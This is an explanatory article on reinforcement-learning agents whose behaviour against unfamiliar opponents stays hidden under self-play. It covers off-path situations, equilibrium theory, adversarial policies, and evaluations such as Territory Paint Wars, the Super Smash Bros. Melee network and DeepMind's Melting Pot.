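# Behaviour that learned policies show only against unfamiliar opponents, and how to test for it

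## What does it mean for training to hide part of a policy's behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. It acts in an environment, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward over a whole game or task. When the environment contains other agents, what the agent learns depends on which opponents it has played. An agent that has matched its training opponents over millions of games may retaliate, blunder or show an unexpected skill when it meets one that plays quite differently, and its earlier results may contain no sign of this. Researchers have built several kinds of test to find such behaviour, and understanding them requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory.

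### Policies, games and self-play

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π that takes the agent's internal state, essentially a summary of what the agent has observed so far, and returns an action. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of chess, where the policy determines the move for any position on the board. A deterministic policy always returns the same move for the same position, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to moves (say, 70% to one and 30% to another) and picks one at random according to them. The policy is now usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

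*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game over many steps, with any number of players, as a loop. In a two-player game, each player receives its own observation and picks an action at each step. The environment then moves to a new state and sends each player a reward. Because the new state depends on both actions, neither player alone controls which situations it will face.

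Training can take millions of games, far more than people could play, so the opponents are usually other programs. In self-play, an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself, or agents that train alongside it. Murphy explains the simplest version with chess. The board is symmetrical, so one policy can play both sides if the program swaps the pieces around before each of the second player's moves. The opponent can then be treated as part of the environment, and ordinary single-agent methods apply. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, reached superhuman strength in chess and Go this way.

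### On-path and off-path situations

Situations that arise when a policy plays its usual opponents are on-path, and all others are off-path. The distinction comes from game theory. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described players who each do the best they can given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct on-path but may be wrong off-path, and the errors can last indefinitely because no player ever observes anything that contradicts them. A neural network need not hold beliefs in that sense, but it also gets no evidence from situations that play never reaches.

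A formula makes the boundary exact. From a given starting state, the probability that a particular course of play *h* occurs is a product over its steps:

P(*h*) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × σ(bₜ | hₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy and σ the opponent's, a and b are their actions, hₜ is the play up to step t, and T is the environment's rule for getting from one state s to the next. If the usual opponents never make a certain move, σ is zero for that move, so the product is zero and every situation that can be reached only through that move is off-path. Those situations become on-path against an opponent that does make the move, even though π's weights have not changed. In practice the boundary is a matter of degree, and a situation that comes up once in ten million games is off-path for most purposes.

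A policy's repertoire is everything it would do across all the situations it could be put in. A network returns an output for every input, so the repertoire is complete when training ends. Watching the policy play its usual opponents shows only what it does in situations that can arise against them. Training can hide the rest without anyone concealing it, because the situations that would reveal it do not come up.

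### Three policies that look the same

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work through by hand. In each of ten rounds, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) uses the same payoffs and notes that, for a fixed number of rounds, standard theory prescribes defection in every round, while people in experiments often cooperate, especially early in long games. The policies below are simple, well-studied rules that a learner might plausibly end up with, though they are not ideal play under that theory.

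One policy always cooperates. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger, as *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match.

Each of the three policies cooperates ten times and scores 10 × 3 = 30, whether it plays a copy of itself or either of the others. The complete records of moves are identical, so no statistic computed from these games can distinguish the policies. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) makes this point about unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. It adds that a similar construction exists for any deterministic strategy in the repeated game, citing a 1987 result by Boyd and Lorberbaum.

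Each policy now plays a scripted opponent, whose behaviour was written by hand in advance. This opponent defects in round 3 and cooperates in the other nine rounds, whatever the policy does.

| Policy | Rounds 1–2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds 5–10 | Total | Scripted opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 + 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 27 | 32 |
| Tit for tat | 3 + 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 29 | 29 |
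| Grim trigger | 3 + 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 41 | 11 |

One unusual move in ten is enough to distinguish the three policies. Grim trigger scores 41 because the scripted opponent keeps cooperating while it loses 5 points to 0 in every round, so the score does not make grim trigger the best of the three. Suppose instead that grim trigger plays a copy of itself, and someone makes the copy defect in round 3. The first player defects from round 4 on, the copy responds by defecting from round 5 on, and both finish with 17. The same off-path behaviour can therefore score well against one opponent and badly against another.

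The test also misses much of the policy's behaviour. A policy that retaliates only after two defections in a row would score 27 here, the same as one that never retaliates. Before round *n* the opponent can have made any of 2ⁿ⁻¹ sequences of choices, so opponents can put a deterministic policy into 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations over the ten rounds. Play against a copy shows what the policy does in ten of them, and the round-3 defection adds seven more.

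With 1,023 situations, a computer could check every one in an instant, but this quickly becomes impossible as games grow. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated robot games in which each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. A tester can feed such a network a made-up observation and read off the action, but can't do this for every possible observation because these quantities are continuous. Many made-up observations would also describe situations that no opponent could bring about.

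Economists who study human players met the same obstacle. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010) wrote in *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma* that a strategy must specify an action after every possible history, yet each game produces only one history. They therefore asked participants to fill in a plan of five answers, one for the opening round and one for each combination of the two players' last choices, and later used the plan to play on the participants' behalf. In the version published under the same title, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) also tried to recover people's strategies from their round-by-round choices alone, and found that this works fairly well under certain conditions.

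That result does not necessarily weaken the case for special tests, because participants in the experiment met a new partner in every match and often faced defection. In the second phase of the 2010 experiment, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 7% to 80%, depending on the payoffs and the expected length of the game. Ordinary play therefore produced many of the situations that distinguish strategies, whereas self-play between two copies of a cooperative policy produces none. An observer who guesses at the missing behaviour is also likely to guess that it includes punishment. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people who saw records that fitted several strategies equally well tended to infer one that punishes.

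### Leftover responses, untrained guesses and triggerable blunders

An odd reaction to an unfamiliar opponent can have quite different causes, and it helps to give them separate names.

A leftover response is one the policy learned earlier in training, when its opponents' behaviour made it useful, and has had no occasion to use since. For example, a pricing algorithm might still respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of its own, long after its rivals stopped cutting. Such a response may not survive, however. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that under self-play agents may forget how to perform well against earlier versions of themselves, so a policy's past skill is weak evidence that it still has that skill.

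If no training opponent produced a situation, the policy's behaviour there is an untrained guess. A policy whose partners never defected must still play something after a defection, and what it plays depends on how the network extends the patterns it learned elsewhere. The guess can be sensible, but the policy can also take a rule of thumb that always worked in training and apply it too far in an extreme state, as Adam Gleave described in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

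A triggerable blunder is a bad response that a suitable opponent can repeatedly cause and benefit from. For example, a simulated runner keeps losing to a blocker that lies on the ground. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these losses. Gleave and colleagues report that blockers that moved at random or not at all beat the runner in under 1% of games, while a normal opponent won 47% and a blocker trained specifically against the runner won 86%.

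Most triggerable blunders presumably start out as untrained guesses. A guess becomes a triggerable blunder if an opponent can count on the response and gains by it. A test has to tell leftover retaliation, untrained guesses and triggerable blunders apart because they call for different conclusions. Leftover retaliation is a working strategy, and it will affect any rival that provokes it. An untrained guess may come out differently if someone trains the same network again from another random start, in which case it reveals little about the training method. A triggerable blunder gives every opponent who knows about it a way to win. A single surprising game is consistent with all three cases. Replaying the provocation shows whether an opponent can rely on the response, and saved copies from earlier in training can show whether the response was ever useful to the policy.

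### What ordinary testing measures

Standard evaluation has a policy play many games against its training opponents, similar agents or a fixed field of rivals, and reports an average, such as a win rate, mean score or rating. This average weights each course of play by P(*h*) from the formula above. A situation those opponents never bring about gets a weight of zero, however badly the policy would handle it.

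This average is often the right number to use. If the three prisoner's dilemma policies only meet copies of themselves, 30 is a perfect forecast and the differences between them don't matter. The forecast fails when the opponents change, and the average doesn't show how badly. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports that in a small territory game, the win rate between two agents training together stayed near 50% while one agent's win rate against a random player fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Two equally matched players split their games about evenly regardless of how well they play.

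Agents' rankings can also depend on which opponents they face. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares 20 trained agents, grouped by training recipe, at a card game with chance and hidden cards. One recipe did best against each of four outside opponents: a random player, a hand-written bot and two language models. The same recipe came near the bottom in the playoff among the trained agents. Neither ranking is wrong, since they average over different situations. The order below first place differed across the four outside opponents, so those results shouldn't be read as a true order of strength that the playoff had hidden.

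An unfamiliar opponent isn't always informative. A tester who had tried only the random and motionless blockers would have concluded that the runner copes well with unfamiliar play, and would have missed the weakness that the trained blocker exposed. To understand when an unusual opponent reveals something that standard evaluation misses, we first need to look at how training does and doesn't change the parts of a policy that the training opponents never bring into use.

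## Why does training leave behaviour against unfamiliar opponents unsettled?

Training changes a policy based on the games it plays, and the opponent partly determines what happens in those games. A policy can therefore have behaviour that appears only against unfamiliar opponents, though this argument has exceptions that matter in practice.

### How the argument runs

Many game-playing agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which shifts the policy's weights a little after each batch of games. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, give a formula for the direction of that shift, and note that it still holds when there are several agents and each observes only part of the game:

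∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) q(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's weights and J(θ) is its expected total reward per game. The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In situation s, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect from then on after taking a. The term μ(s) is how often s arises while the agent plays with its current policy.

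The formula sums one term per situation, each weighted by μ(s). If two terms are otherwise equal, a situation that makes up 1% of play counts a thousand times as much as one that makes up 0.001%.

The opponents affect training through μ. The earlier formula for P(*h*) implies that, whatever the agent does, μ(s) is zero for any situation that can be reached only through a move the opponents never make.

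The term for s then drops out of the sum, so no reward earned in s corrects what the policy does there. Its behaviour in s is either left over from earlier training or an untrained guess, and it also depends on generalisation, meaning the side effects of updates made for other situations. These side effects can be large because all situations share the same weights, so the policy's behaviour in s may change a great deal during training.

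Good results against the usual opponents can't show how the policy will behave in s, because J, like the averages in standard evaluation, gives s a weight of zero. The same argument applies to Q-learning, another common method, in which the agent estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Those estimates also come from situations that arose in play.

### A market with one newcomer

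A small game shows how this can happen. A newcomer decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent either shares the market, which gives both firms 2, or starts a price war, which costs both firms 1. Let p be the probability that the newcomer enters, and f the probability that the incumbent responds with a price war. The incumbent's expected payoff is

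J = 4(1 − p) + p(2 − 3f)

J falls at a rate of 3p as f rises, because a price war is 3 points worse than sharing but can happen only if the newcomer enters. The training pressure to give up the price war therefore weakens as entry becomes rarer, and disappears at p = 0. The newcomer's own payoff is p(2 − 3f), so it learns to stay out whenever f is above two thirds.

When both firms learn at once, taking tiny steps along their own gradients at the same rate, the outcome depends on where they start. If p starts at 10% and f at 90%, f falls only to about 88% before the newcomer stops entering altogether, and f then stays there. If f starts at 75% instead, the newcomer ends up always entering and the incumbent always sharing. In the first case, the incumbent gets 4 in every game, the most the game offers. Against a newcomer that entered regardless, it would average about −0.6, while sharing would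 bring it 2.

The outcome with the price war is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The newcomer would lose about 0.6 on average by entering, and the incumbent can't get more than 4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates this for reinforcement learning as a point where one more step of improvement by any single agent changes nothing. The definition restricts the incumbent's off-path behaviour only as far as needed to keep the newcomer out, so every f from two thirds to 100% satisfies it.

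Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard, subgame perfection, in 1965. It requires the players' policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is roughly the rest of the game from any point where the players know what has happened so far. Under this standard, the incumbent in the market game must always share the market after entry, because a price war would only lose it money. Garrido-Merchán equates subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality for single agents, which requires the best policy to choose well from every state.

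One way to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium is to solve the last decisions of a game first and then work backwards. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this procedure to prove that the finite-length games it studies have such an equilibrium. Working backwards covers every part of the game, including parts that good players would avoid, whereas training by trial and error normally starts from the opening and covers only the parts that play reaches.

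### Can exploration fill the gaps?

Learning agents sometimes try actions other than the one they currently rate highest. In self-play their opponents do the same, so unusual situations do arise. In a small game, this can be enough for an agent to learn how to respond to them. If the newcomer entered at random in 1% of games, the incumbent would eventually learn to share.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proves a more general result for repeated games in which players remember a limited stretch of past play. If every player plays each action with at least some minimum probability and has low regret in a suitably strict sense, the players' policies come close to subgame perfection. Low regret here means roughly that a player could have gained little by playing differently.

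Larger games require an impractical amount of exploration. Suppose an opponent has ten actions and picks one at random 5% of the time. The probability that it makes a particular move it would otherwise never make is 0.5%, and the probability of a particular run of five such moves is 0.005⁵, or about three in a trillion. An agent that trains against this opponent will see many isolated random moves but almost no sustained plans, such as a blocker that lies down and stays there.

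Developers also commonly reduce exploration as training goes on, because random moves lower reward. Srinivasan and colleagues did this in their poker experiments. An agent may retain the responses it learned to its opponents' early random moves, or later updates may overwrite those responses.

Gaps in coverage can affect even fairly small games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tested a method that trains several new policies from one shared stock of recorded games, instead of collecting fresh games for each. The method worked in Kuhn poker, a three-card game that the existing policies covered fully, but its results diverged from those of the standard method in Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds.

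A program can also keep learning when it meets an unfamiliar situation. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a method that continues policy-gradient training during play, in the part of the game that the players have reached. The opponent's unfamiliar moves therefore help determine what the program trains on. The argument above applies most directly to policies whose weights stay fixed after training.

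### Do networks generalise well enough?

The missing terms may do no harm if a network generalises to situations that did not occur in its training. Researchers have tested whether networks do this by putting agents into situations that other agents produced.

In an early study, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Amidar, a single-player video game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agents used a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, which was then a leading method for such games. The researchers distinguished situations that an agent meets under its own policy, situations that it could reach but doesn't, and situations that no sequence of moves can produce.

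The agent was put in unfamiliar but reachable situations by having it take 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game, or take over from a human player or a differently trained agent. The impossible situations were made by editing the board before the game began. Filling in a single line segment in one case cut the agent's reward to a tenth, although the edit left it slightly closer to finishing the level. On some edited boards the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered one segment.

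Games were shorter on the edited boards than in the reachable situations. No opponent could create those boards through play, so the most striking failures are weak evidence of the risk from opponents. Training on a wider range of situations improved behaviour even outside that range. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored nearly twice as much as the standard agent, both when it took over from humans and on the edited boards.

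*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) reports a larger test with simulated robots. The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robot bodies and four training algorithms. They recorded 200 runs from each agent, kept the best 100, and picked five moments from each of those. Other agents had to take over at those moments and keep the robot from falling. As a check, the original agents also continued from the same moments, and they rarely fell, so it was possible to recover from those positions.

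Both columns below give the percentage of attempts that ended in a fall for two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC. The strangers were agents trained with the same algorithm from a different random start.

| Robot body | Algorithm | From own states | From strangers' states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
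| Walker2d (two legs) | SAC | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper (one leg) | PPO | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Hopper (one leg) | SAC | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Each Humanoid agent had found its own posture for keeping its balance, and a plot of the situations that six of them visited showed almost no overlap. An agent that took over therefore had to correct a posture it had never met. The Ant is much harder to tip over, so ordinary generalisation was nearly enough. SAC rewards agents for varying their actions, which probably explains why its agents fell less often than PPO's, but this extra exploration did not come close to eliminating the falls. The SAC agents' failure rates on the Humanoid also varied widely, averaging 38% with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, as one would expect if much of the behaviour consisted of untrained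 guesses.

Lan and colleagues also started many of an SAC agent's training runs from strangers' states. Using one stranger's states raised the Humanoid failure rate from 38.0% to 55.7%, possibly because the agent overfitted to that stranger. With four strangers, the rate fell to 24.0%, and with sixteen, to 13.2%. This supports the argument fairly directly, because changing which situations arose in training changed the agents' behaviour in other strangers' situations.

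There is no opponent in either of these tests. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already examined what happens when the other player is unfamiliar. They trained a pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then had agents from different pairs play each other for 100 games per pairing. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, compares the average combined reward D of agents that trained together with the average O of agents that didn't:

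loss = (D − O) / D

In Lanctot and colleagues' game of laser tag, each agent sees part of a grid and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. On the smallest of three maps, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 points per game, while agents that had not trained together scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the larger maps the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. In two other games, collecting apples and reaching a destination, the losses were 0.3% and 2.2%. The researchers suggest that those games required no coordination.

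The laser-tag figures combine both players' rewards in a competitive game, so a lower total means fewer hits, which could come from better evasion as well as worse aim. The figures are good evidence that the agents' results depended heavily on who had trained with whom, but weaker evidence that each agent had become worse at the game.

An agent can also do well on a test of this kind and still have a serious weakness. Gleave and colleagues point out that the simulated robots they studied beat a range of opponents and so were not closely fitted to one training partner. Like the runner, many still lost to opponents trained specifically against them. Random and motionless opponents did much better in penalty shoot-outs than against the runner, winning as many as 30% to 50% of them. A goalkeeper can win a shoot-out because the kicker misses, so unfamiliar behaviour may not explain all of those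 losses.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained two chasers to catch one fixed runner in a game of tag. Agents trained with a standard method did well in training, but their performance dropped sharply with an unfamiliar runner or fellow chaser. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) paired separately trained self-play agents in a cooperative game. The pairs scored very low in the more complicated layouts, even when the agents had trained with a lot of randomness.

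As a clear counterexample, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play from five random starts, and they succeeded about as often with separately trained partners as with their own. Roads presumably leave drivers less room to develop private conventions. Across these studies, agents seem to cope best when the task is forgiving or when separately trained agents end up in similar situations, though nobody has tested that explanation systematically.

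### What an equilibrium guarantees

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium policy guarantees the agent a minimum average payoff against every opponent. Let u(π, σ) be the agent's average payoff when it plays policy π against an opponent with policy σ. The opponent's average payoff is −u(π, σ). Let π* and σ* form a Nash equilibrium, and let v = u(π*, σ*) be the value of the game.

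Since σ* is one of the opponent's best choices against π*, no other policy σ can earn it more:

−u(π*, σ) ≤ −u(π*, σ*)

Multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality:

u(π*, σ) ≥ u(π*, σ*) = v

An agent that plays π* therefore averages at least v against any opponent, including unfamiliar ones. In a symmetric game v is 0, so the agent at least breaks even on average. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value.

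The guarantee covers the average over the whole game, counted from the start. An equilibrium policy can therefore blunder off-path, as long as no opponent can use the blunders to push its average below v. For example, π* may waste the advantage it gains when an unfamiliar opponent makes a bad mistake.

The guarantee also fails in games that aren't zero-sum. The incumbent's price war was part of an equilibrium worth 4 to it, but a newcomer that always entered would lower the incumbent's average payoff to −0.6. The guarantee fails in zero-sum games with more than two players too, because two opponents can change their behaviour at once.

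Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the agent has to reach an equilibrium policy or come close to one. Researchers call the remaining gap its exploitability, and self-play doesn't always close it, because each update improves a policy against its current opponent, which is also changing. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, but simple gradient learning can circle that point without reaching it.

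Srinivasan and colleagues found that the average of the policies over time converged in every small game they tried. However, a network normally stores only its latest policy, and computing the average can require storing a lot of past data. Their update rules were not guaranteed to reach equilibrium, although they got close in small poker games.

Such circling is possible when a game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give another simple case, the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and when agent v = (v₁, v₂) plays agent w = (w₁, w₂), its score is

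v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If self-play on a disc of radius 1 starts from the agent (1, 0), the best reply is (0, −1), followed by (−1, 0) and then (0, 1). Each new agent beats the previous one by 1, the largest possible margin, so a record of wins against the latest opponent would show steady success. But the best reply to (0, 1) is the starting agent, (1, 0), which beats it by 1, so the sequence repeats. The agent at the centre, (0, 0), ties with everyone and is the equilibrium, but self-play by best replies never reaches it.

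Most games have this problem, but less severely. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating and the difference between two ratings determines the result, so an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. They note that self-play has worked well in chess and Go, where such ratings are a useful model.

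They also compared self-play with three methods that build a population of agents, using two highly non-transitive games about dividing limited resources. Self-play did worst in both games when they counted only its final agent, but that comparison favours the population methods, which can mix several policies. When they kept every agent that self-play produced, it still came last in one game, by a smaller margin, but slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in the other. Some of the useful behaviour was in earlier agents that ordinary self-play discards.

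A tournament can also fail to reveal a cycle if one of the cycle's members is missing. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Among agents that play only rock or paper, paper always comes out ahead, and nothing in the results suggests that another kind of opponent would beat it.

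## What do hand-written and held-out opponents reveal?

The most direct way to look for hidden behaviour is to fix the policy's weights, have it play many times against an opponent unlike those it trained against, and record the results. These tests have revealed serious weaknesses and, less often, unexpected skill. The findings depend heavily on the choice of opponent.

### Choosing the opponent

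| Opponent | What the test can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | Whether the policy still has basic skills | Almost never carries out a plan |
| Motionless player | Whether the policy can make progress unopposed | Produces very few situations |
| One fixed strategy, such as always playing rock | Whether the policy notices a pattern and exploits it | Each strategy needs its own script |
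| Rule-based bot | How the policy copes with purposeful play in another style | Takes expert knowledge to write, and may have weaknesses that inflate the policy's score |
| Normal opponent with one odd habit | How the policy responds to that habit | Tests one habit at a time |
| Earlier copies of the policy | Whether it still beats opponents it used to beat | May share the policy's blind spots |
| Held-out trained opponents | How the policy copes with skilled, unfamiliar play | Requires extra training and checking |

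The first three take a few lines of code, so they are easy to include, but their results need a reference point. In a symmetric game, two random players beat each other equally often, so a policy that wins 55% of its games against a random player has learned very little. A second policy trained directly against the test opponent gives a rough idea of the best possible score.

The tester also has to play enough games. If a policy wins a share p of n games, the 95% margin of error is roughly

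1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Near p = 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 games, 7 for 200 and 4 for 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many games, so the total quickly becomes large when there are many opponents.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) tested saved copies of a simulated badminton player against 30 fixed opponents taken from different points in training, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later copies usually beat earlier ones, with some exceptions, and Ding warns that a policy can do well against recent opponents while remaining vulnerable to an older style. Each result has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, and one or two in every 30 will fall outside it by luck. A cluster of exceptions among neighbouring copies is therefore better evidence of a weakness than a single bad result.

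A win rate also doesn't show what the policy did differently. Ding addressed this by placing several copies in the same position, with the shuttlecock and the opponent fixed, and comparing the shots they chose. Any difference in shots then comes from the policies, because the copies did not reach the position through their own play.

### A collapse that self-play results did not show

Territory Paint Wars is a small game that Singh built to study how self-play goes wrong. Two agents, Pink and Green, move around a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. The game lasts 250 steps. At every step, each agent either moves one tile or locks the tile it is on, which prevents the other agent from ever repainting it. The agent with more tiles at the end wins. Two random players won equally often over 1,000 games, so neither starting position has an advantage.

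The two agents, Pink and Green, had separate networks and learned by playing each other. After 84,000 training games, Singh's first version won only 26.8% of its games against a random player, because of five mistakes in the program. One mistake gave the bonus for a locked tile again at every later step, until it far outweighed all the other rewards. Another left the agents with no reward for winning.

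With all five mistakes corrected, Pink won 73.5% of its games against a random player after 8,000 training games. After 12,000 it won only 21.6%, much worse than if it had moved at random. Throughout the decline, its win rate against Green over the most recent 100 games stayed near 50%. Singh attributes the decline to the two agents adapting more and more closely to each other's habits and getting worse at playing anyone else.

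This example shows that a policy can fail in a way standard evaluation can't detect, but Singh measured the collapse in only one training run, so we don't know how often it happens. Singh also doesn't describe what Pink did wrong in the lost games, so we can't tell whether it had forgotten useful responses or was making untrained guesses.

Singh then replaced Green with a random player in 20% of training games. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Pink won an average of 77.1% of its test games against a random player, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The best run won 93.9% and the worst 55.7%. Each run played only 100 test games, so the two weakest can't be reliably distinguished from an even score.

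The average is encouraging, but the random player was now both a training opponent and the test opponent, so the result shows that Pink kept a skill it continued to practise. Singh did not test whether Pink also improved against other unfamiliar opponents. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Singh compared ten runs with the change to a single run without it.

Singh also trained variants that each left out one of the corrections. One variant received unscaled observations, with positions from 0 to 9 alongside a step count of up to 250. It reached a win rate of 97% to 100% in self-play but only 12.6% against a random player. This variant kept the 20% of random games, so adding them isn't always enough. A high self-play win rate can also be as misleading as an even one.

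The collapsed pair can't be a Nash equilibrium if the aim is to win the game, although Singh describes it as one between two narrowly specialised policies. No player in a Nash equilibrium can gain by changing only its own policy, but Green could have gained by moving at random. Green was winning about half its games against Pink, while a random player won about 78% against the same Pink.

The same conclusion follows from the fact that an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even on average against any opponent. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and ignoring the few ties, Pink averaged about 0.216 − 0.784 = −0.57 against the random player. In any such game, a clear losing record against even one scripted opponent proves that a policy is not an equilibrium policy.

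However, training also rewarded the agents for gaining and locking tiles, and these rewards don't cancel out between the players. Pink and Green might conceivably have been in equilibrium in the game defined by the full training rewards, but Singh presents no evidence of this.

### An early case from a fighting game

The unfamiliar opponent can also be a person. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a network to play a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. It learned by playing old versions of itself for two weeks, always as the same character on the same stage. The researchers then took it to two tournaments. In their published results against ten professionals, ranked between 16th and 70th, it scored 65 knockouts and conceded 36, coming out ahead against each of them.

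One player then found that if the network's opponent crouched at the edge of the stage, the network did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the network had never faced such a poor strategy when playing old copies of itself. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the network with crouching opponents, and they don't report how many times the trick worked.

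An earlier experiment in the same project shows that rule-based bots are weak test opponents, because an agent can score highly by exploiting a single weakness in the bot. Firoiu and colleagues first trained agents against the game's built-in computer player, and the agents learned to beat it at its highest difficulty. Some did so by standing near the edge and letting the computer player attack. Its first blow landed, but its second missed and carried it off the stage. The researchers judged that agents trained this way would not challenge even low-level competitive players.

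### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot applies the same idea on a much larger scale. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) combines a game world, called a substrate, with a group of agents, called bots, that the tested agents have never encountered. Researchers can train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but not with the bots. The score is the average reward of the tested agents only.

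In some tests the bots are in the majority, so the tested agents have to adapt to their habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which expands the original, describes a test in which four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. A berry ripens faster when more of the plants share its colour, so the four have to switch to green. Other tests put the tested agents in the majority and check whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar bots are present. Others fill every place with copies of one agent to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

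The bots are part script and part trained network. A designer decides what a bot should do and trains it with rewards for particular events, such as cleaning a polluted river. Simple rules can then switch between trained behaviours. One bot, for instance, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it. The designers watch each candidate for 10 to 30 games and reject any that haven't learned the intended behaviour. This takes more work than writing a random player, but the resulting bots can see, move and pursue a plan competently.

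To compare results across games, Melting Pot converts the tested agents' average reward R into a score:

score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

R_worst usually comes from a random player, and R_best from an agent trained directly against the bots in that test. Both can mislead. In a coin-collecting game, the random player did so badly that every trained agent got a good score, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, the random player did better than any trained agent because it mostly stayed out of the way of competent bots.

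The clearest evidence of hidden behaviour comes from agents that shared rewards during training. In two coordination games, and for two of the three learning methods that Leibo and colleagues tried, these agents did about as well in self-play as agents trained on individual rewards. With unfamiliar bots, they did worse and scored closer to the random player. Leibo and colleagues explain that agents with shared rewards had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Standard evaluation in self-play would not have revealed this difference.

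Unfamiliar partners don't explain every low score. In the cooking games of the first version of Melting Pot, no agent beat the random player even in self-play. The second version has more than 50 game worlds and 250 tests. Agapiou and colleagues found that their agents scored close to random on three groups of games, and above random on most others but with much room for improvement. They had not tuned each method carefully, and describe the results as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve.

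Held-out opponents can also be a poor test of the ability their designers want to measure. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with four game worlds and 51 new tests, whose bots the entrants could not inspect. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier method, but the winner had written its agents' rules by hand, with a separate program for each game. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. In one territory game, two entrants' agents killed the only stranger and then divided the land between them.

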